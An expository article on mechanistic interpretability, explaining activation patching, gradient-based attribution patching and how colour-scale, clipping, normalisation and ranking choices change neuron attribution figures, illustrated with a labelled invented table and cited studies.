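# How display scales and ranking rules affect neuron attribution figures

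## What a neuron attribution figure shows and how it is made

A neuron attribution figure shows how much individual neurons in a neural network affect one output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what computations a trained network performs, use these figures to decide which neurons to examine more closely. The figure usually takes one of two forms. One is a coloured grid with layers along one side and neurons along the other, where stronger colours mark larger effects. The other is a ranked list or bar chart of only the neurons with the largest effects, perhaps ten or fifty of them. Both forms start from the same measurements, and the researcher has to make several decisions before drawing either.

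### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model maintains a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, at every token position. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for an interpretability library, describes this vector as the sum of the token and position embeddings and the output of each layer.

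Each layer adds to that sum twice, first through attention heads, which move information between token positions, and then through an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to produce a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token.

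The neurons sit inside the MLP blocks. In GPT-2, according to the architecture appendix of *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), each block has a single hidden layer, which reads the normalised residual stream and applies a nonlinear function, GeLU. With x for the normalised residual stream at one position, the block computes

MLP(x) = W_out · GeLU(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

A neuron is one entry of the hidden vector GeLU(W_in · x + b_in), and its activation is that entry's value. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's column of W_out, which is a fixed direction, and adds the result to the residual stream. The block's output is therefore a sum with one term per neuron, plus a bias. Each neuron's contribution is well defined as a result, but the neuron itself may not have a readable meaning. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) work with single neurons throughout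 *AtP*, but concede that the evidence increasingly favours other directions in activation space as the units with a readable meaning.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. *MARS-M* (2025), a paper on training methods, lists these dimensions in its architecture table. The hidden layer of each MLP block is four times as wide as the residual stream, which gives 3,072 neurons per layer and 36,864 in the whole model. Much of the field's plotting practice developed around attention heads, of which the model has only 144. A grid has room to show a value for every head, but not for every neuron.

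### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a neuron's effect by experiment. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model.

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", for which the correct next word is "Paris", and stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in", for which the answer is "Rome", and records the output.
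3. In the patched run, the researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in" again but overwrites the activation of one component with the value stored from the clean run. The model then computes everything downstream of that component as usual.

Patching a neuron replaces one number at a single token position, or one number at every position if they are all patched together. If the output then shifts towards "Paris", the neuron carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The two prompts normally need the same number of tokens so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

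The method misses neurons that respond only to what the prompts have in common. A neuron that responds to English text, or to sentences about locations, takes much the same value in both runs, so swapping one value for the other changes almost nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patching result concerns the difference between the clean and the corrupted prompt. A pale cell in the finished grid therefore means that the neuron did not matter to this difference, although the model may well need it to answer the question.

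The researcher also needs a number that summarises the output. A common choice is the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". A component that raises both logits equally does not change this difference. The difference also converts directly into odds, so a value of 3.5 means that "Paris" is about 33 times as probable as "Rome". Some researchers use the probability of the correct answer instead, which can pick out different components.

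Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, as above, is called denoising. Noising patches in the other direction. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and overwrites one activation with its value from the Colosseum run, to see whether the model still answers "Paris". Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, so Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two as mirror images.

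In their toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds to the two words together and raises the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising flags the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, because the model needs all of them to produce the answer. Denoising flags only the neuron, because restoring just the head still leaves "Peace" missing. But if either of two neurons can produce the answer alone, denoising flags both and noising flags neither. So two correct figures of the same model, on the same prompts, can highlight different neurons.

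### The normalised effect

Raw changes in logit difference are hard to compare across tasks, so researchers usually rescale them. Writing LD for the logit difference in each run, the normalised effect of a denoising patch is

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch left the output unchanged from the corrupted run, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean logit difference. A negative value means that the patch pushed the output further towards the wrong answer. A value above 1 means that the patch raised the logit difference in favour of the correct answer above its level in the clean run. Under noising, the same formula is read in reverse, so 1 means that the patch did no damage. If a caption omits the direction of patching, readers can therefore take the figure to mean the opposite of what it shows.

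In the TransformerLens notebook, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", where the correct answer is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes only the name after the comma, from "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct answer. The average logit difference is 3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the corrupted ones, a gap of 7.10. A neuron whose patch raises the logit difference by 0.071 would score 0.01.

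High scores can also mislead. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that in a symmetric task like this one, a patch can score 0.5 just by damaging the output. If the damage leaves both names equally likely, the logit difference is 0, halfway between −3.55 and 3.55. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers separately to see whether the correct one rose or the wrong one merely fell.

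### Estimating the effect with gradients

Patching every neuron in GPT-2 small takes 36,864 patched runs per prompt pair, even if each run patches a neuron at all positions at once. Patching each position separately on a 15-token prompt takes 552,960 runs. For Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a single 1,024-token prompt.

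Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. For one neuron with activation a, the estimated effect of a denoising patch is

(a clean − a corrupted) × (∂LD / ∂a)

where the gradient ∂LD/∂a comes from the corrupted run and says how fast the logit difference changes as the activation moves. Suppose a neuron has activation 0.2 in the corrupted run and 1.7 in the clean run, with a gradient of 0.04. The estimate is 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06, and dividing by the gap of 7.10 gives a normalised effect of about 0.008. Two forward passes and one backward pass supply the activations and gradients for every neuron at once. Nanda puts the saving at roughly 30,000-fold for a sweep over attention heads and positions in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on a 100-token prompt.

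The estimate follows a straight line from the corrupted activation, so it is inaccurate where the model's response curves. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it matched real patching well for attention heads but badly for the residual stream and for the first MLP layer as a whole. Kramár and colleagues tested single neurons, which Nanda had not, in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. The estimate generally found the important neurons with far less computation than any alternative they tried, but it missed a few. A neuron can affect the output both directly and through later layers. When these two effects nearly cancel, a small error in one can make the estimate orders of magnitude smaller than the true effect, and the neuron would then be missing from the figure. To address this, they recompute the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, and average the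 absolute values of the results.

### From measurements to a coloured grid

By this stage the researcher has chosen the prompts, the direction of patching, the output measure, how to treat token positions, and whether to patch or to estimate. The result is a table with one row per neuron, one column per prompt pair, and one effect in each cell. The researcher then turns this table into a grid in five more steps, each of which involves a choice.

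1. Averaging over prompts. The researcher chooses how to reduce each row to one number. The TransformerLens notebook takes the plain mean over eight prompts, made from four sentence frames with the names both ways round. (Where its charts have a token axis, the labels come from the first prompt only.) A plain mean lets positive and negative effects cancel; Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging their estimates, to prevent this.

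2. Normalising. The researcher chooses what to divide by, and also when. The notebook averages first and then divides by the average gap of 7.10. Dividing prompt by prompt would give a slightly different figure, because the gap between clean and corrupted runs is about 6.5 for the first two sentence frames and 8.4 for the fourth. A rise of 0.1 in logit difference would count as 0.015 on the second frame and 0.012 on the fourth.

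3. Setting the colour range. The researcher chooses the lowest and highest values that get distinct colours, or lets the software choose. In Matplotlib, a standard Python plotting library, the default limits are the minimum and maximum of the data, so a single extreme neuron can set the scale for all the others. The notebook uses different software and fixes the midpoint of the scale at 0.

4. Clipping. If some values lie outside the range, the researcher chooses what happens to them. Matplotlib's documentation gives a small example: with a range of −1 to 1 and clipping on, the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 become 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. The documentation warns that readers may misinterpret the data, since −2 now looks exactly like −1. With clipping off, the software can give out-of-range values a colour of their own.

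5. Assigning colours. The researcher chooses a palette and a rule for mapping numbers onto it. The notebook uses a red-to-blue palette, pale in the middle, so effects near zero fade into the background and the hue shows the sign.

Space is a further problem for neurons. Even at one pixel per neuron, a grid of 12 rows by 3,072 columns is wider than an ordinary 1,920-pixel screen, so the researcher has to merge neighbouring neurons, show one layer at a time or drop most of the data.

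### From measurements to a list of top neurons

The more common solution is to drop most of the data. The researcher first picks a ranking rule, the quantity that orders the neurons, and then shows only the top k. Nanda mentions two options, ranking by absolute value or taking only the largest positive effects, which differ because some components push strongly against the correct answer. The TransformerLens notebook ranks attention heads by absolute effect and keeps ten.

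To avoid judging heatmaps by eye, Zhang and Nanda count an attention head as detected if its effect is at least two standard deviations from the mean effect. This rule does not fix the number of detected heads in advance, but it makes each head's status depend on the spread of all the other effects. Researchers could apply the same rule to neurons.

Ten attention heads are 7% of the 144 in GPT-2 small, but ten neurons are less than 0.03% of its 36,864, and even a list of a thousand neurons would leave out more than 97% of them. Studies that examine neurons in far more detail also cover only a small share. *Darkness Visible* (2026) interprets 27 neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small as a routing program and describes the roughly 3,040 others as opaque. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that its focus on a subset of neurons "ignores the vast majority of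 overall network computation".

A researcher can also combine the two methods by drawing a coloured grid of only the top neurons. The default colour range then depends on these neurons alone, so the reader cannot tell how far they stand out from the ones left out.

### Exploratory and confirmatory patching

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two uses of patching. In exploratory patching, the researcher patches components across the model, usually one at a time, to get an idea of which ones are involved in a behaviour. In confirmatory patching, the researcher has a hypothesis about which components produce the behaviour, patches many of them at once and checks whether the behaviour changes as expected. They advise narrow variations between prompts for exploration, which help isolate what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirmation.

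Almost every neuron attribution figure comes from an exploratory sweep. This matters most when the values are gradient estimates, which Nanda presents as a way to generate hypotheses. He suggests checking the top estimates with real patches, and Kramár and colleagues build that check into their method by patching neurons in descending order of absolute estimate. The check removes neurons whose estimates were too high, but it misses important neurons ranked too low to be checked, so Nanda and Kramár and colleagues all worry more about false negatives than false positives.

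Re-measuring neurons one at a time is also not confirmation in Heimersheim and Nanda's sense. Suppose a figure lists 20 neurons and its caption says they are responsible for recalling that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A confirmatory experiment would noise the other 36,844 neurons together, across many landmarks, and check whether the model still names the right city.

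## How scales and ranking rules act on one fixed table of effects

The following table is invented and small enough for a reader to check by hand what each display choice does. It gives the normalised effect under denoising for each of eight neurons in two layers of an imaginary transformer, averaged over 100 prompt pairs. Positive values favour the correct answer. The standard error indicates roughly how far the mean would shift with another 100 prompt pairs from the same source.

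| Neuron | Layer | Mean effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | +0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 10 | +0.06 | 0.01 |
| C | 10 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| D | 10 | +0.02 | 0.025 |
| E | 20 | +0.08 | 0.02 |
| F | 20 | −0.09 | 0.03 |
| G | 20 | +0.07 | 0.01 |
| H | 20 | 0 | 0.01 |

Real sweeps can be even more lopsided. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 completes a span of years. For each of the 3,072 neurons in one MLP block, they patched the neuron's direct contribution to the logits. Most neurons had almost no effect.

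### One colour range for every neuron

As Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization* explains, plotting software colours a cell by converting its number to a position between 0 and 1, then looking up the colour at that position in a palette, or colour map. A sequential colour map runs in one direction, such as from white to dark blue. A diverging colour map has two hues that meet at a neutral colour in the middle. Patching effects can fall on either side of a meaningful zero, so a diverging map suits them as long as zero gets the neutral colour.

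A symmetric linear scale guarantees this. With x for a neuron's mean effect and M for the largest absolute effect in the table,

colour strength = |x| / M

and the sign of x decides the hue. Here M is 0.40, so the colour range is ±0.40. A gets the full colour and F gets 0.09 / 0.40 = 22.5% of it. The other six are paler still.

These percentages are positions along the palette, and experiments would be needed to measure how strong each colour looks to a reader. But pale cells are easy to overlook. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) remark in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that the largest values drive visual comparisons of saliency maps, which predict where people look in an image, and that small values are barely noticed.

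The next table gives the colour strength of all eight neurons on this scale and on three others.

| Neuron | Mean effect | One range, ±0.40 | Separate range per layer | Clipped at ±0.10 | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.40 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | +0.06 | 15% | 15% | 60% | 39% |
| C | −0.05 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% | 35% |
| D | +0.02 | 5% | 5% | 20% | 22% |
| E | +0.08 | 20% | 89% | 80% | 45% |
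| F | −0.09 | 22.5% | 100% | 90% | 47% |
| G | +0.07 | 17.5% | 78% | 70% | 42% |
| H | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Min-max scaling and the position of zero

Matplotlib's default colour range, from the lowest value in the data to the highest, amounts to min-max scaling:

position = (x − min) / (max − min)

The lowest value here is F's −0.09 and the highest is A's 0.40, so F moves to position 0 and A to position 1. H, which has no effect, moves to 0.09 / 0.49 = 0.18.

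On a sequential map, F is now the palest cell in the grid, while H has a visible tint. A reader who takes pale to mean unimportant will overlook F, which has the second-largest absolute effect. On a diverging map, the neutral colour falls at position 0.5, which corresponds to an effect of 0.155. Every neuron except A is below that value, so B, D, E and G all appear in the hue that readers associate with negative effects.

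Plotting libraries offer several ways to put zero back in the middle of the palette, and the resulting figures differ. Matplotlib's centred scale extends the range equally in both directions, here to ±0.40. seaborn, a Python library built on Matplotlib, has a "center" option for heatmaps. Since *v0.8.0 (July 2017)*, this option has kept the colour bar at the limits of the data and left part of the palette unused. The bar would run from −0.09 to 0.40, and F would still get 22.5% of the full negative colour.

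Matplotlib also has a two-slope scale, which stretches each side of zero separately. Its documentation gives the example of a map where the land rises much higher than the sea is deep. The colour bar would again run from −0.09 to 0.40 with zero at the neutral colour. F would get 100% of the negative colour, C would get 56% of it, and E would still get 20% of the positive colour. C would therefore look almost three times as strong as E, although its effect is smaller.

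### A separate range for each layer

A researcher who draws one panel per layer may let each panel have its own range. With M_layer for the largest absolute effect in the neuron's own layer,

colour strength = |x| / M_layer

Layer 10 contains A, so its range stays at ±0.40 and its colours do not change. F has the largest absolute effect in layer 20 (0.09), so its colour intensity rises from 22.5% to 100%. F now looks as strong as A, although A's effect is more than four times as large. G (0.07) looks about five times as strong as B (0.06).

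Bertoldo and Arrustico (2023), in *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images*, use both separate and shared ranges for heatmaps that show where a picture contains a defect. Their model adds up the scores of many components. They give each component its own range to see what it encodes, because this brings out small differences between images, and they use one range for all components when comparing them.

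Readers can be misled if they compare magnitudes across figures that were normalised separately. *Feature Accentuation* (2024), a paper on image models, describes this problem for heatmaps of single images. Separate normalisation can amplify minor values in an image that lacks a feature and tone down values in an image full of it, until the two look alike. To avoid this, the paper sets the range from a large collection of images.

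The same would happen with layers of neurons. If every effect in layer 20 were ten times smaller, so that F had −0.009 and E had 0.008, the panel for that layer would look the same except for the numbers on its colour bar. A grid with separate ranges therefore needs a separate colour bar for each layer.

### Clipping at a fixed value or at a percentile

Clipping at a limit L gives

colour strength = min(|x|, L) / L

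With L = 0.10, F rises to 90% and the gaps between B, E, F and G become easy to see. But A, at 0.40, gets the same colour as a neuron at 0.10 would, so F looks almost as strong as A.

Researchers often set the limit at a percentile of the data instead of a fixed value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) recommend this in *SmoothGrad* for maps of how sensitive an image classifier is to each pixel. A few pixels have far higher values than the average, so without a cap the map may be almost entirely black. They found a cap at the 99th percentile sufficient. seaborn's "robust" option similarly computes the range from quantiles when the user has not set limits.

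Cutting the colour scale at the 99th percentile of absolute effects would change little in the eight-neuron table, because that percentile (0.378 with the usual interpolation) lies just below the largest absolute effect. But in GPT-2 small, which has 36,864 neurons, the same cut gives about 369 neurons the extreme colour. The strongest of these might have 50 times the effect of the weakest, and the figure would not show the difference. Any list of the top ten or top hundred neurons by absolute effect would consist entirely of neurons from this group.

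The number of saturated neurons also grows with the model. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, according to the architecture table in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026), so the same cut would saturate about 3,072. Because a percentile is relative, it saturates 1% of the neurons even in a sweep where no neuron has a meaningful effect. With a fixed limit such as ±0.10, such a sweep would stay pale.

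### Power scales

A power scale raises the colour strength to a chosen power γ (gamma):

colour strength = (|x| / M)^γ

With γ = 0.5, the square root, F rises from 22.5% to 47% and D from 5% to 22%, while A stays at 100%. Small effects become visible and, unlike with clipping, different effects always receive different strengths. But the reader can no longer judge ratios from the colours, because A's effect is 4.4 times F's while its colour is only 2.1 times as strong. A power above 1 weakens small effects, so squaring would reduce F to 5%.

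Matplotlib's guide advises users to have a good reason for using a power scale and to tell viewers explicitly that they are using one, since people are less familiar with power scales than with linear or logarithmic ones.

Matplotlib's built-in power scale can misrepresent signed effects because it maps the whole range linearly onto 0 to 1 before applying the power. With a range of ±0.40, an effect of zero maps to 0.5 and then to √0.5 = 0.71, while F maps to 0.39 and then to 0.62. Both end up on the positive side of a diverging map. To get the strengths in the table above, the researcher has to take the square root of the absolute value and then restore the sign, which Matplotlib allows through user-defined functions. A symmetric logarithmic scale also brings out small effects of either sign and treats both directions alike. It has to be linear around zero, where the logarithm would diverge,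 and the researcher has to choose the width of that linear range.

### Which scales keep the order

A function f is strictly increasing if f(x) is less than f(y) whenever x is less than y. Any scale of this kind, applied to all neurons at once, keeps them in their original signed order. The symmetric linear scale, min-max scaling, the two-slope scale and the signed square root all qualify. (A palette has a limited number of colours, however. With 256 of them spread over ±0.40, each covers a band about 0.003 wide, and neurons closer together than that may look identical.)

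Clipping keeps the order of neurons inside the range, but those outside it become tied because the scale is flat beyond the limit. Separate ranges keep the order within each layer, but neurons in different layers can change places because each layer has its own function. In the example, A and F become tied. A ninth neuron in layer 10 with an effect of 0.30 would get 75% of full colour, less than G's 78%, although its effect would be more than four times G's.

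Readers of a diverging map compare cells by their distance from the neutral colour. This distance matches the order of absolute effects only if the scale treats positive and negative values alike, so keeping the signed order is also not enough. The two-slope scale and min-max scaling treat them differently, which made C look stronger than E and F look the weakest.

### Ranking by signed or absolute effect

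A list of top neurons depends on the ranking rule. Three rules give three different orders for the same eight neurons. The colour scale does not affect the list because it does not change the underlying numbers.

| Place | Signed mean | Absolute mean | Absolute mean / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (+0.40) | A (0.40) | G (7) |
| 2 | E (+0.08) | F (0.09) | B (6) |
| 3 | G (+0.07) | E (0.08) | E (4) |
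| 4 | B (+0.06) | G (0.07) | F (3) |
| 5 | D (+0.02) | B (0.06) | A (2) |
| 6 | H (0) | C (0.05) | C (1) |
| 7 | C (−0.05) | D (0.02) | D (0.8) |
| 8 | F (−0.09) | H (0) | H (0) |

Only E is in the top three under all the ranking rules. F is last by signed mean but second by absolute mean. The signed rule suits a researcher who wants the neurons that push hardest towards the correct answer, while the absolute rule suits one who wants the neurons that matter most in either direction. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the absolute value of its mean effect, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the sign may be of interest.

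If a figure also displays absolute values, the reader loses the sign. E and F then appear as two neurons of similar importance in the same layer, and a caption might say that both help the model to answer correctly. In fact F works against the answer. If their effects simply added up, patching both would give −0.01, close to nothing. (They may well not add up. Wu and Barez (2025), in *Query Circuits*, point out that the effect of corrupting two connections together differs in general from the sum of the separate effects.)

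Smilkov and colleagues dropped the sign in their image maps because they found that absolute values gave clearer maps for photographs. This may be because the sign of a pixel's gradient depends on context. For example, a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce opposite signs. For handwritten digits that are always white, a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class. A positive patching effect likewise always means a shift towards the correct answer, so dropping the sign discards more information here than it does for photographs.

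The ranking also depends on whether the researcher takes absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose H has an effect of +0.10 on fifty prompts and −0.10 on the other fifty. Its mean is then 0 and its standard error 0.01, as in the table. H ranks last by the absolute value of its mean, but its mean absolute effect is 0.10. Kramár and colleagues average before taking absolute values in their definition of a contribution, but take absolute values first in their gradient estimate. A neuron like H can therefore have a high estimate but a contribution of zero by their definition, even if the estimate for every prompt is exact.

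### Ranking by effect over standard error

Dividing the absolute mean by its standard error measures how clearly the mean differs from zero. By this rule, G comes first with 0.07 / 0.01 = 7, and A falls to fifth. The rule favours neurons whose effects are measured precisely, even if those effects are very small. A neuron with a mean effect of 0.001 and a standard error of 0.0001 would have a ratio of 10 and rank above all eight, although patching it changes almost nothing.

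A neuron with a high ratio can still act differently from prompt to prompt. With 100 prompts, the standard error is one tenth of the standard deviation, which measures the spread of effects between prompts. G's standard deviation is therefore 0.10, larger than its mean of 0.07. If its effects follow a bell curve, G pushes towards the wrong answer on about a quarter of the prompts. More prompts would raise G's ratio further without making its effects more consistent.

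A ratio of 3, like F's, would be convincing for one neuron chosen in advance, but it is weak evidence for a neuron picked from a full sweep. If none of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small had any true effect, and their measured means followed a bell curve around zero, about 100 of them would still reach that ratio by chance.

Zhang and Nanda's rule for detecting attention heads instead standardises by the mean and standard deviation of all the effects in the sweep. It subtracts the same mean from every effect and divides by the same standard deviation, so the signed order doesn't change. Ranking by distance from the mean does change the order. The mean of the eight effects is 0.061, so B (0.06) is closest to it and ranks last, while H, which has no effect, moves up to fourth. In a full sweep the mean is usually much nearer zero, which makes this distortion smaller.

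### Means, medians and the case of neuron A

Neuron A has by far the largest mean effect, and its standard error is half that mean. Suppose its effect is 10 on four of the 100 prompts and 0 on the other 96. The mean is then 40 / 100 = 0.40, the standard error is 0.20, and the median is 0.

A ranking by absolute median would put A level with H at the bottom. This is a fair summary of A's effect on a typical prompt, but it leaves out the four prompts where A has a large effect. The same problem arises for any neuron that acts on fewer than half of the prompts. For example, a neuron that fires only for landmarks in France could be essential to those prompts and still have a median effect of 0 across landmarks in general.

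The ratio of mean to standard error does not describe A well either. When a neuron has the same effect on 4 of 100 prompts and none on the rest, the ratio is about 2 regardless of the effect's size. If A's four values were 1,000 instead of 10, its mean would be 40, but its ratio would still be about 2.

Small prompt sets make such neurons easy to miss. If A acts on 4% of prompts, a random sample of eight prompts, the number used in the TransformerLens notebook, has a 72% chance of containing none of them. A's mean effect would then be exactly 0. If the sample contained one such prompt, the mean would be 1.25.

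A's pattern may occur in real models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that replacing some neurons' activations with their average improved the mean logit difference but reduced accuracy. The paper's hypothesis is that this raised the correct answer's score a great deal on some prompts and left others unaffected. The experiment did not establish this, but a plot with one dot per prompt would show such a pattern directly. For a short list of neurons, the dots take little space, and they would show that A's bar depends on four prompts.

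### Normalising before or after averaging

A normalised effect of 10 can come from a large change from the patch or from a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose that on A's four prompts the gap is 0.1 and the patch raises the logit difference by 1. On the other 96 prompts, the gap is 4 and the patch changes nothing.

Here d is the raw change on one prompt pair and g is that pair's gap. Normalising before averaging gives the mean of d / g, which for A is (4 × 10 + 96 × 0) / 100 = 0.40. Normalising after averaging gives the mean of d divided by the mean of g, which for A is 0.04 / 3.844, or about 0.01.

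The two calculations differ only in how they weight the prompts. Normalising first gives each prompt pair a weight of 1/100. Normalising afterwards weights each pair's d / g in proportion to g, if all the gaps are positive. The four prompts then have a combined weight of about 0.1% instead of 4%.

This decision alone can change the whole figure. If the other seven effects stay as they are, A drops from first place to seventh by absolute mean, and F's 0.09 becomes the largest absolute effect. On a symmetric linear scale, F then goes from 22.5% of full colour to 100%, although its effects are unchanged.

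Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found the same sensitivity in published work in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They re-tested the circuit that *Interpretability in the Wild* describes in GPT-2 small, a set of attention heads that together complete sentences about two named people. The test replaces the activations of everything outside the circuit with averages and measures the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains. Taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores than the original method, which averages before taking the percentage. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

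That result concerns a whole circuit, and the denominator is the full model's logit difference instead of the gap between two runs. The same instability can affect neurons, because any ratio becomes unstable when its denominator is close to zero. How often this would reorder a list of neurons depends on how many prompt pairs have small gaps.

Wu and Barez show that small gaps can distort normalised scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, again for circuits. They measure the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one marketing question, a small Llama model scored −0.04 on the clean version and −0.16 on the corrupted one, a gap of 0.12. The circuit scored 0.10, which normalises to 2.15, more than twice the score for full recovery. On another question, the model scored higher on the corrupted version (0.39) than on the clean one (0.17), so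 the gap was negative. Dividing by a negative gap reverses the sign of every effect, so a neuron that lowers the probability of the correct option would count as helpful on that prompt.

They propose a bounded score that is 1 when the circuit matches the full model exactly and falls to 0 when it misses by at least the gap, in either direction. Applied to single neurons, this score would turn each of A's four values of 10 into 0, along with every negative effect, including F's. It is therefore better suited to evaluating circuits than to ranking neurons. A simpler precaution for a ranking is to leave out prompt pairs whose gap is below a stated minimum. In the invented data, a minimum of 0.5 would remove exactly the four prompts on which A has any effect, so A's mean effect would be 0.

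## Studies that redraw the same values on a different scale

The eight-neuron example shows how a change of scale can mislead, but its numbers are invented, and there is little direct evidence from real figures. A few papers plot the same attention weights, image-region scores or learned-feature activations in more than one way, but none of them redraws a grid of patching effects for neurons or attention heads.

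### Latents of a multi-layer sparse autoencoder

The closest case inside a language model comes from Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a small number of active units. For an activation vector x, it computes

h = ReLU(TopK(W_enc · x − b_pre))

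and rebuilds x as W_dec · h + b_pre. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of h is called a latent. Like a neuron, a latent has one number as its activation and adds a fixed direction to the output. But a latent belongs to the autoencoder, while a neuron is part of the language model itself.

Most sparse autoencoders are trained on a single layer. Lawson and colleagues trained one autoencoder on the residual stream vectors from every layer, so the same latent can be active at several layers. For Pythia-70m, a small language model, their default autoencoder has 32,768 latents, and at most 32 are active on any one vector.

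Their heatmaps show at which layers each latent is active. The colour of a cell stands for a share:

share of latent j at layer ℓ = total activation of j at layer ℓ / total activation of j at all layers

Many latents are spread across several layers over 10 million tokens, but most are active at only one layer on the single prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave".

Each latent's shares add up to 1, so a latent that rarely fires looks as strong as one that fires constantly. Lawson and colleagues acknowledge that this discards the relative frequency and size of the activations. They therefore redraw both heatmaps from the raw totals, using a power scale with γ = 1/4 for the 10 million tokens and γ = 1/2 for the single prompt. They describe the new heatmaps as qualitatively similar to the normalised versions.

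Two invented latents, P and Q, show what the redrawing can change. The last three columns give colour strengths.

| Latent and layer | Total activation | Share | Raw total, linear | Raw total, γ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, layer 3 | 9,000 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| P, layer 4 | 1,000 | 10% | 11% | 58% |
| Q, layer 3 | 9 | 90% | 0.1% | 18% |
| Q, layer 4 | 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |

Both latents peak at layer 3 in every version. P and Q look identical when drawn as shares. When they are drawn as raw totals on a linear scale, Q is almost invisible. The power scale makes Q visible again, but it also makes P look far less concentrated at layer 3 than it is.

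Lawson and colleagues give no number for how similar these versions are, so two of them could be "qualitatively similar" and still differ in ways they didn't measure. They also changed the totals and the colour scale at the same time, so the separate effect of each is unknown. All their heatmaps sort the latents by average layer, which produces the same drift from early to late layers whatever the colours are.

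The two heatmaps also use different values of γ, so a cell at 1% of the maximum gets 32% of full colour in the heatmap for 10 million tokens but only 10% in the one for the single prompt. This difference alone would make latents look more spread out over many tokens than on one prompt, which is the contrast the paper reports. A Spearman correlation between the cell values of the two heatmaps would have avoided this problem, because a power scale does not change the order of the cells.

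The paper's main conclusion has numerical support that does not depend on colour. The paper treats each latent's shares as a probability distribution over layers and computes its variance. Over many tokens, the variance within individual latents makes up 54% to 88% of the total variance across all latents. For a single token, a latent's variance is only about 1% to 10% of its variance over many tokens. These ratios still give every latent equal weight, however weak it is, so they don't recover the magnitudes that the normalisation removed.

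*VisualScratchpad* (2026), a tool for inspecting models that process images and text, lets users choose whether its heatmaps of tokens against latents show raw values, values normalised by row or values normalised by column. The paper uses column normalisation because the raw values were difficult to analyse and because normalising by column shows whether a latent responds to certain tokens or to all of them. Finding the strongest latent overall would require the raw values.

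### Attention maps

Attention weights measure how much one token position reads from each of the others. They are often extremely uneven, because many heads direct most of their attention to one or two uninformative tokens, called attention sinks. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) draws maps of attention rollout, which combines the weights of successive layers, for two texts and six language models. It draws each map twice, the second time setting to zero any value more than three standard deviations above the mean of its row.

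Setting outliers to zero hides the largest values, whereas clipping leaves them at full colour. Suppose a row has 20 weights, one of 0.81 and nineteen of 0.01. The mean is 0.05 and the standard deviation about 0.17, so the cut-off is about 0.57 and the large weight becomes zero. If the colour range then adjusts to the data, the nineteen small weights go from 1.2% of full colour to 100%, and the token that received most of the attention becomes the palest in the row. Applied to neurons, this method would in effect delete the strongest ones from the figure.

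*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) instead takes the logarithm of the attention weights, clips it at a lower limit and rescales the result to the range 0 to 1. The stated reason is that extreme values distort drawings of the raw weights. The paper concludes from the maps that a Qwen model pays little attention to the worked examples in its prompt. However, how much attention the maps appear to show depends on the lower limit. With natural logarithms and a limit of −10, a weight of 0.01 would be drawn at 54% of full colour.

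Normalised colours are easier to read if the caption defines them, as *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) does. Its heatmaps compare how a model divides its attention between documents under two prompting conditions. The paper converts the attention in each layer or head to shares, then subtracts one condition from the other. Red means a larger share for that document and blue a smaller one. If a layer's total attention to the documents halved but the split between them stayed the same, the figure would show no change.

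### Four normalisers for one explanation

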